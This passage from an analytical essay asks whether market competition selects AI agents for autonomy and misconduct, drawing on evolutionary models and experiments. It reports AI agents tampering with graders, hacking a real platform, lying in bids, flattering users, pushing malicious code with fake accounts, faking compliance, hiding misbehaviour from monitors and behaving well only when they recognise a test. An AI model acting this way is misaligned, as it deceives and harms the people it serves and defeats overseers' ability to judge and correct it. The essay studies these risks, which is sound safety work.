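Breeders could reverse it by changing what they selected. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes an experiment in which Muir and colleagues kept each family of hens in a shared cage and judged the cage as a whole. Mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. A retailer could similarly judge a group of agents by the whole shop's profits instead of judging each agent by its own savings.

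Geneticists have an equation for such side effects, which *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* sets out for any number of traits. Let trait 1 be agency and trait 2 be rule-breaking. The average amount of rule-breaking then changes in each round of selection by

Δz₂ = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Here β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly selection directly favours agency and rule-breaking, respectively, and each is negative if selection penalises that trait. G₂₂ is the heritable variance in rule-breaking. G₂₁ is the heritable covariance between rule-breaking and agency, which is positive if more agentic systems tend to break more rules.

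In an invented example, the covariance between agency and rule-breaking is 0.3, selection for agency has a strength of 0.5, the variance in rule-breaking is 1, and buyers penalise rule-breaking with a strength of 0.2. Selection for agency adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to rule-breaking and the penalty subtracts 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, so rule-breaking falls by 0.05 per round despite its correlation with agency.

Buyers can penalise only the violations they notice. If they notice 75 per cent of violations, the effective penalty is 0.15, which cancels the effect of selecting for agency. If they notice fewer, rule-breaking rises every round, even though buyers punish every violation they see. If they notice half, it rises by 0.05 per round.

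Penalties also slow the increase in agency. If the variance in agency is 1 as well, agency would increase by 0.50 per round without the penalty but by only 0.44 with it. A developer that enforces the rules therefore improves its agents' effectiveness a little more slowly than a rival that doesn't.

The premise fails if the covariance is zero or negative. It could be negative if, for example, agents that read their instructions more carefully are both more effective and more obedient. With a covariance of −0.3, selection for agency would by itself reduce rule-breaking by 0.15 per round.

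The covariance can also change. *How does the strength of selection influence genetic correlations?* attributes correlations in organisms partly to mutations that affect both traits and partly to selection that favours certain combinations. In *Rapid reversal of a potentially constraining genetic covariance*, Steven, Anderson and colleagues (2019) tried to break such a correlation in the plant *Silene latifolia*, whose males tend to have thinner leaves if they produce more flowers. They bred from families with unusual combinations of the two traits. After four generations, the covariance had reversed sign in one of their two lines, while the other line still resembled the unselected plants.

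Developers have more direct methods than plant breeders. They can train an agent on jobs that reward persistence only when the agent stays within the rules, or redesign the agent altogether, which the equation doesn't allow for. Even in biology, *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) concludes that correlations bias the direction of evolution but don't necessarily hold back adaptation. The equation gives no reason to expect a positive covariance in AI agents, so experimenters have to measure it.

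### When buyers see only the results

Selecting agents by how good their work looks can favour an agent that hides its mistakes, like the refund agent that wrote persuasive explanations. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how strong this effect can be. In the model, many copies of an agent face the same choice between finishing a task and following a rule. The environment rewards one of the two actions. The copies that took it reproduce, and the others disappear.

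Suppose the environment rewards finishing the task 80 per cent of the time and keeping the rule the other 20 per cent. A single copy has the best chance of surviving if it always finishes the task. But if every copy does that, the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards keeping the rule. In the long run, the fastest-growing lineage has 80 per cent of its copies finish the task and 20 per cent keep the rule. Selection produces each behaviour in the proportion that the environment rewards it, whether or not anyone wants those proportions.

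A retailer might always want its agents to follow its payment rules but audit them in only half of the months. It keeps the agents that followed the rules in audited months, and in the other months it keeps those that saved the most money, which are the ones that broke the rules. By the model's logic, half the copies in the fastest-growing lineage will break the rules.

Random spot checks on individual agents would have a different effect, because the lineage would no longer risk losing every copy at once. With the same all-or-nothing rewards, selection favours rule-breaking if the retailer checks fewer than half of its agents, and rule-following if it checks more than half. Near that threshold, a small change in the number of checks could therefore change the behaviour of nearly all the agents.

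In the extreme case, a test environment rewards only finished tasks, so selection favours agents that always finish them, "whatever objectives the agent was built with". Brennan and colleagues connect this to older work on organisations, including Steven Kerr's 1975 account of firms that reward one behaviour while hoping for another.

Brennan and colleagues also describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks. An independent investigation found that the agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators also recorded refusals and restraint. We would expect such misconduct if selection had rewarded scores alone, but Brennan and colleagues point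 out that the incident doesn't show how the agents acquired this behaviour.

This premise fails where buyers can see what they care about. If people never reward breaking a rule in some situation, the fastest-growing lineage never breaks it there. Whether selection favours cheating or good conduct depends on how good the test is.

### When the owner gains and others lose

Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent cancels orders at the last minute whenever it finds a cheaper supplier. This earns the retailer $2,000 a month and costs its suppliers $5,000. Like the agent that pays refunds late, it does what the retailer wants, so the retailer keeps it.

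In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) imagines companies across a whole economy harming outsiders. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back lose business. The automated companies then trade mainly with one another. People enjoy cheap goods until they find they can't stop the companies, which eventually use up the farmland, water and air that people need. Critch varies which jobs disappear first and how banks respond, but the story ends the same way. He argues that aligning or shutting down one system or company may not be enough, because the competitive pressure would remain.

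The story is not a pure case of harm by obedient agents, because training has left the companies with opaque objectives, and even their own boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. If the systems were still serving their shareholders, we would need to explain why they let the shareholders run out of water.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any AI betraying them or seeking power. It argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Labour receives about 60 per cent of America's national income, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of its output. If AI replaced most workers, less money would reach ordinary consumers, and firms would have less reason to make what those consumers want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits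 would also depend less on its citizens. All of this could happen even if every AI system followed its designers' intentions, so Kulveit and colleagues regard aligning individual systems as insufficient.

The premise fails when those harmed can make the owner pay. If the suppliers charge $5,000 a month for late cancellations, the retailer loses $3,000 a month overall from its agent's habit of cancelling late and will stop it. Similarly, people who lost their wages could keep their influence through votes, taxes or shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies could use their growing wealth to weaken such protections. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress and so leave out anything that might halt the process.

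Where the premise does hold, it predicts harm to society but gives no reason to expect disobedience.

### When competition weakens the checking

According to the bottleneck argument, which Kulveit and colleagues also make, competition discourages strict human oversight. With less checking, people notice fewer violations. In the worked example, rule-breaking falls by 0.01 per round if people notice 80 per cent of violations but rises by 0.03 if they notice 60 per cent, with no change in the agents' design.

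People may also lose the skills they need to check AI. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider people who either keep abilities that don't depend on AI or rely on it completely. Those who keep their abilities have fewer descendants in normal times, but when AI fails, only they have descendants. In the long run, selection favours a share of independent people equal to the chance of a failure divided by the proportion of descendants they lose by staying independent. If AI fails in 3 per cent of generations and independence reduces a person's descendants by 30 per cent, only a tenth of people will keep their abilities. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people remain who could control it. The same reasoning might apply to firms that keep expert staff in case AI fails, though firms can change such a policy much faster than a population can evolve.

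But firms can remove human approvals without checking less. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. The premise also fails where the operator bears all the harm from mistakes, or where regulators require every competitor to do a minimum amount of checking.

### A model in which helping people can pay

Lo and Zhao mainly ask when competition would favour AI systems that benefit people. In their special sense of the word, an *aligned* copy of an AI system gives up some of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a *self-directed* copy spends all of its resources on making more copies. Copies that share a model and a way of behaving form a *lineage*.

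Aligned lineages that help people might make them richer and better able to support AI. But rival lineages would benefit from that support too, without spending resources on helping, so people's gratitude to AI in general doesn't give aligned lineages an advantage.

Shared failures can give aligned copies an advantage. A fault in a model's weights or an energy shortage may disable every copy in a lineage at once. The copies then survive if humans restore them or if the lineage can restore itself. If humans prefer to restore aligned copies, a lineage that includes some grows more slowly in normal times, because those copies help humans, but it loses less in a failure. Since growth compounds, a few near-extinctions can outweigh many years of faster growth.

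Let q be the chance of a shared failure in each round of training and deployment, and c the fraction of its resources that an aligned copy gives up. Humans restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. Let a be the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of humans' ability to restore it. If humans offer help only after failures, the share of aligned copies that grows fastest is

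f = q/c − (1 − q)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − q)a/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, with a maximum of 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second reflects help that reaches self-directed copies by mistake, and the third reflects the lineage's ability to manage without people.

With a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy of human targeting | AI's self-restoration, relative to humans' | Aligned share |
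|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

Selection stops favouring any aligned copies once targeting accuracy falls below about 85.5 per cent, even if the lineage depends completely on humans for restoration. The same happens once self-restoration exceeds about 20.4 per cent of human capacity, even if people target perfectly. AI can therefore lose the incentive to help people long before it stops needing them.

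A lineage could cross the self-restoration threshold by investing in backups. If a unit of resources gives more protection when spent on backups than on serving humans, selection shifts abruptly from service to backups. A lineage could also cross the threshold just by growing, if people's capacity for restoration is fixed and shared among all the copies. A lineage with self-restoration at 10 per cent would be at 20 per cent once the AI population had doubled.

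Rewards in ordinary rounds change the result more than anything else. Suppose people reward copies after these rounds too, with the same accuracy. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward worth 12.5 per cent of a copy's normal resources would make up for what the copy loses by helping, and selection would favour a fully aligned lineage. This is probably closer to today's market, where customers pay for working systems much more often than they rescue failed ones. Customers would still need to be able to tell which systems benefit people.

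Even if some copies are aligned, there may be too few for people to survive. If each aligned copy did as much good as a self-directed copy did harm, and AI's influence grew without limit, people would survive only if more than half the copies were aligned. In the table's best case, 20 per cent are. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of plausible-looking parameter values, with no self-restoration, and found enough alignment in only 2.4 per cent of them. With rewards of 20 per cent in normal times, the figure rose to 36.4 per cent. They warn that these percentages are not the odds of survival, because nobody knows how likely the various parameter values are.

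### Why careful targeting may be scarce

People have to inspect AI systems to know which ones deserve help, and that takes effort. If everyone benefits from the resulting alignment, targeting help in this way is a *public good*, and each person does better by leaving the work to others. In the model, selection among humans then eliminates those who target their help, and alignment disappears as a result.

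Targeting can survive if the people who do it keep some of the benefit, but only if enough people already do it. Suppose careful people always help the right systems and everyone else chooses at random. With the numbers in the table and no self-restoration, more than 71 per cent of people would have to be careful before selection favoured any alignment. Below that level, careful people get no benefit from targeting and are worse off for doing it.

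Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited trait that spreads over human generations, which is far too slow to matter for AI policy. The incentive to leave safety checks to others arises much sooner. If one retailer pays to audit a model and the developer fixes the faults it finds, every other retailer that uses the model gets the improvement free. A testing body that all the retailers had to fund would remove the advantage of waiting for someone else to pay.

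### When strong penalties reward evasion

People can also restrict the systems they judge to be self-directed. In a simpler version of the model, without shared failures, Lo and Zhao suppose that people misjudge 10 per cent of honest and openly self-directed copies, and that real compliance reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent. A copy could instead fake compliance, which reduces growth by 15 per cent, or escape human control, which reduces it by 20 per cent. Copies that do either are never penalised. The table compares their growth with that of an unpenalised self-directed copy.

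| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Fakes compliance | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

A weak penalty disadvantages self-directed copies less than compliance would, so they win. A very strong penalty harms honest copies that people misjudge, and copies that fake compliance overtake the honest ones. Real compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalised misbehaviour visible in a model's reasoning, and the model learned to hide the misbehaviour when the pressure was strong.

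Strong penalties need not backfire if people judge accurately. With the other numbers unchanged, an error rate below about 5.6 per cent would let honest copies beat fakers even if people removed every copy they judged to be self-directed. But if faking were less of a handicap than real compliance, no penalty would favour honesty. Whether punishment can domesticate AI therefore depends more on how accurately people judge and how hard they are to fool than on how harsh they are.

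Alignment that depends on penalties may also disappear when the penalties end. Suppose helping reduces a copy's reproduction by 5 per cent per round, there are 50 rounds in a human generation, and people neither reward aligned copies nor favour them after failures. The ratio of fully aligned copies to self-directed ones would then fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value within that generation.

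### What the model assumes

The insurance effect depends on copies of a lineage acting independently, so that some help people while others don't. But copies of one model with the same instructions may well act alike. Lo and Zhao also consider the extreme case in which all copies take the same action, where selection favours either full alignment or none. With perfect targeting and the failure rate and cost used above, selection would favour full alignment only if self-restoration was below about 0.6 per cent of human capacity. In the main model, some alignment survives until self-restoration reaches 20.4 per cent.

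Most of the results also assume that the AI population has already reached the fastest-growing mix. In some simulations, reaching that mix took between 12 and 45 human generations, during which people would have redesigned their AI systems many times. The model leaves out most of what developers and firms do, and its AI systems don't plan ahead or try to influence the people who judge them. Nobody has measured how often the required kind of failure occurs. Lo and Zhao therefore present the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

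The model also concerns agents that can restore themselves, whereas competition has so far mostly rewarded a different kind of autonomy, the ability to act without approval. The hands-off retailer's agent issues refunds without approval, but it stops when the retailer stops paying for its computers. Competition could remove every approval in the industry without giving such agents the ability to restore themselves. That would change if operators began to buy agents that could rent computers, repair their own software and restart after a failure without staff. A retailer that loses sales whenever its systems fail at night might want such an agent.

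## What experiments with competing AI agents have found

Lo and Zhao's results depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how accurately people can tell which AI systems help them. Experiments can at least show whether competition changes how AI agents behave. Researchers have applied competitive pressure by deleting unsuccessful agents and copying successful ones, by letting an agent rewrite its own instructions after a contest, and by training a model on whichever of its messages an audience preferred. Hendrycks's argument is mostly about deletion and copying. These experiments all bear on the misalignment claim, but none made more autonomous agents compete against less autonomous ones, so they provide almost no evidence on whether agents will become common.

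### A market that never checked the answers

The arithmetic market described earlier fined agents for wrong answers, and their accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a second market, which charged agents for the length of their output and never checked whether the answers were right. Accuracy there fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Agents in both markets started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer they submitted. The results are averages over ten runs for each set of rules. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

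| | Fines for wrong answers | Charges for output | No selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for a wrong answer | 500 units | None | None |
| Charge for each token | None | 1 unit | None |
| Accuracy, first and last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |

At the start of the second market, the average agent spent 309 units to earn 100, so it would have gone bankrupt within five rounds. Agents whose instructions discouraged them from showing their working lasted longer, and the experimenters copied those instructions. Near the end, the instructions included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word". Agents got paid even for wrong answers, and nine out of ten answers were wrong.

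Accuracy fell because language models do arithmetic more reliably when they write out the steps. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and tokens per answer had a correlation of 0.82, so one accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the other. The correlation was almost as strong (0.78) in the runs without selection, so competition didn't create it. Competition shortened the answers, and accuracy fell as a result, as the equation for correlated traits predicts. But Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew about this correlation. Their experiment doesn't show whether agents that finish more jobs also tend to break more rules.

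Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the runs without selection, where the experimenters removed and copied agents at random. If this wasn't chance, rewriting tended to make the prompts more careful, and about half of the 57-point improvement in the first market may have come from that. This tendency can't have caused the decline in the second market, because it would have raised accuracy.

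The second market produced worse work, but it didn't give the agents new goals. A silent calculator still tries to answer the question, but does it badly because its instructions forbid it to write out its working. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the result to selfish behaviour as Hendrycks describes it. It fits his broad definition, since the trait helped the prompts spread at the buyers' expense, but no agent was working against anyone.

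The buyers could also have prevented it by fining agents for wrong answers. Judging by the final averages in the two markets, a fine of about 340 units per wrong answer would have made the careful agents more profitable than the hasty ones, even with the charge for output. Both kinds would still have lost money, so a real market would also have needed a higher price. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both traits.

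Charging for output also removed most of the variety among the agents. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection. If an industry's agents all descended from one ancestor, they might inherit the same faults.

The experiment used only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one kind of problem. The agents didn't interact, and they couldn't plan how to survive because they didn't know the payment rules. Agents in real markets can often work out what their customers reward.

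### Bidders that learn from losing

Agents that know they are competing may learn to lie. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with their true costs and abilities.

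After a session, the bidder learned whether it had won, reflected on its strategy and rewrote its own instructions. It did this only once. There was no population of bidders, and nobody deleted losers or copied winners, so competitive pressure acted through self-revision rather than selection.

The study covered six leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the average win rate rose from 6 to 37 per cent after the revision. The agents already lied often before the revision, and competition made them lie somewhat more. The share of turns that contained a falsehood rose from 48 to 63 per cent, and the share of sessions with at least one rose from 88 to 94 per cent.

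Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. The earlier results come from contests in which each bidder made a single proposal and the client had to name a winner, yet no model won more than 10 per cent of them, whether it bid first or second. With only one turn per session, the share of sessions with a falsehood should also equal the share of turns with one, but the reported averages are 88 and 48 per cent. The direction of the change is therefore more believable than its size.

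Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", one that rare alternatives can't displace once a whole population uses it. Their experiment had no population, so it can't establish this. In a smaller test with three of the models, they advised some agents to win by honest means. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contest, although about 40 per cent of its turns still contained a falsehood. But deceptive strategies carried over better to new situations. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all its contests after advice to deceive, but only 67 per cent after advice to be honest.

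This is evidence for the premise that misleading agents do well when buyers can judge only by appearances. The contest ends when the client chooses, before the client could discover on day 15 that the shop isn't ready. A real client might then refuse to pay, sue or warn others. Deception should be less profitable where clients can do these things, and it may harm the bidder's owner as much as the client.

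### Messages trained to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, applied competitive pressure through training. They used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more messages like the one most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

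Training made the messages more popular, though not by much. In contests against the original models, the trained ones won between 50.1 and 57.5 per cent of the time. El and Zou also had GPT-4o check about a thousand messages from each model for harmful content. The results for the version that learned from comments were:

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
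|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The study's abstract reports a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate on the same task fell by more than a quarter. Even small increases could matter across millions of messages, and they occurred although the models were told to be truthful.

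The messages didn't always succeed because of their falsehoods. When Qwen trained only on the preferred sales pitches, it won just 50.08 per cent of contests against its original version, yet the number of pitches with false claims rose from about 9 to 15 in 1,024. The extra training itself may have made the model less careful. To test this, El and Zou would have needed to train a model on randomly chosen messages as a control, like the runs without selection in the arithmetic experiment.

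A repeat of the experiment used a different simulated audience, described by age, education and income instead of short biographies. The messages again became more popular, and on average false sales claims and populism each rose by nearly a fifth. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The link between pleasing an audience and misleading it therefore depends partly on the audience.

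Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons. They couldn't discover that a description was false, whereas a customer would find out on receiving a watch case that wasn't made of the promised silicone. A seller whose competitors make false claims has a reason to do the same, at least until returns or fines cost more than the extra sales bring in.

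Companies that supply AI models can also limit what their customers select for. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier for the sales or social media tasks.

### The same rules with different models

An older experiment shows that the same competition can have opposite effects on different models. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game in which one agent could give resources to another, and the recipient got twice what the donor gave up. All the agents would do well if they all gave, but each could do better by keeping its own resources while the others gave. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see how the recipient had treated its previous partner, so an agent could benefit from a reputation for generosity.

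After 12 rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes ran five groups for each model, and all the agents in a group used the same model. Cooperation grew on average among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly in all five GPT-4o groups, and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

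How much agents gave at the start also seemed to matter. In the three Claude groups where cooperation took off, agents gave away at least 50 per cent of their resources on average in the first generation. In the two where it didn't, they gave 44 and 47 per cent.

Selection for wealth therefore didn't always produce selfish agents, even though every agent was instructed to maximise its own resources. This supports the point that we can't predict which traits will spread just by knowing the rules of competition. But the Claude agents cooperated with other AI agents, not with people, and Hendrycks expects AIs to cooperate with each other. Vallinder and Hughes themselves warn that we wouldn't want companies' agents to cooperate to fix prices.

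Selection may not have caused all of the change. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may have drifted in different directions whenever they rewrote a strategy, even without selection. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule this out, and Pilgrim and colleagues added their runs without selection to avoid the same problem. The models are also two years old, so the result is weak evidence about which current models would cooperate.

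### An update that users liked too much

OpenAI had to withdraw a product that resembled El and Zou's trained models. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how users' approval influenced both the update's training and the decision to release it.

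During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. A modest change could have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.1 points lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.3 points higher on user approval. If approval counts for 10 per cent of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.06 points lower overall, so training discourages it. Above 25 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, and at 30 per cent it leads by 0.02 points.

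OpenAI then tried the new model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of its formal release tests measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the company began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

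The case supports the premise that selecting for approval can favour a trait nobody intended to spread. It is weaker evidence about competition between companies, because OpenAI attributed its decision to users' reactions rather than pressure from rivals. It also supports Boudry and Friederich, since the people in charge noticed the fault, removed the update within days and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases. However, flattery was fairly easy to recognise once millions of people were using the model, and a tendency to hide mistakes might have lasted much longer.

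### Better conduct or better recognition of tests

Another difficulty with tests for more serious misconduct is that the AI system may recognise them as tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately tests models with internet access and with some safety filters switched off.

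Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

The model had no competitors in this exercise, so the incident isn't by itself evidence of selection. The comparison with later models is more relevant, because developers decide which versions to train further and release. In October, AISI (2026) reported that when it replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. Anthropic found a similar improvement when it replayed a separate incident, although Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still behaved harmfully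 at "concerning rates".

This pattern could mean that Anthropic has successfully selected for good conduct. It could also mean that the newer models behave well mainly when they think someone is checking. Invented figures show how both could produce the same test results, assuming that a model never mistakes real use for a test:

| | Share of tests it recognises | Attacks when it recognises a test | Attacks when it doesn't | Attack rate in tests | Attack rate in real use |
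|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Newer model with better conduct | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Newer model that behaves for tests | 80% | 2.5% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

A developer that looked only at the attack rate in tests would be equally willing to release either of the newer models. Recognition of tests may have increased because more capable models notice more, without affecting how they behave. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

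A model could suspect a test without mentioning it, so looking only at runs in which the model doesn't mention one isn't enough. A better method would be to vary how realistic the scenario looks while keeping the opportunity to attack the same. If attacks became more common as the scenario looked more realistic, the good results would be partly due to models recognising the test.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people, and then attacked them. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important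 evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies selected agents for autonomy. Pilgrim and colleagues came closest to the right method, but they selected for accuracy or short answers. Their review of related work mentions no experiment that selected for autonomy.

Such an experiment could use two markets with the same jobs, such as handling refunds, and the same pay for each job done correctly. Agents in both would be allowed to act alone or ask a person for approval, but only one market would charge a fee for each request, which would add pressure towards autonomy. Approval should be optional because an agent that skipped a compulsory approval would already be breaking a rule, and the experiment would then select for the behaviour it was meant to measure. A third group, in which agents were removed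 and copied at random, would show the effect of the alterations alone.

The experimenters would test the agents' goals separately and keep the results from affecting which agents survived. They might give an agent a chance to exceed a spending limit, hide a mistake or prevent its own replacement, in settings that looked like ordinary work. They would need several kinds of test, because an agent that overspends in one familiar situation may only have a bad habit. Finding different ways to avoid control in many unfamiliar situations would be better evidence of a goal. They would also need to vary both the agents' training and their prompts, and to use several underlying models, since results from one may not hold for another.

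If misconduct became more common in the market with the fee than in the other two groups, selection for autonomy would also have increased misalignment. If the rates stayed the same, the experiment would support the view that competition can multiply agents without making each one worse. A small difference would be hard to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in misconduct from 2 to 4 per cent, the experimenters would need about 1,140 independent agents in each group. Ten runs of 20 agents would provide only 200, many of them too closely related to count as independent.
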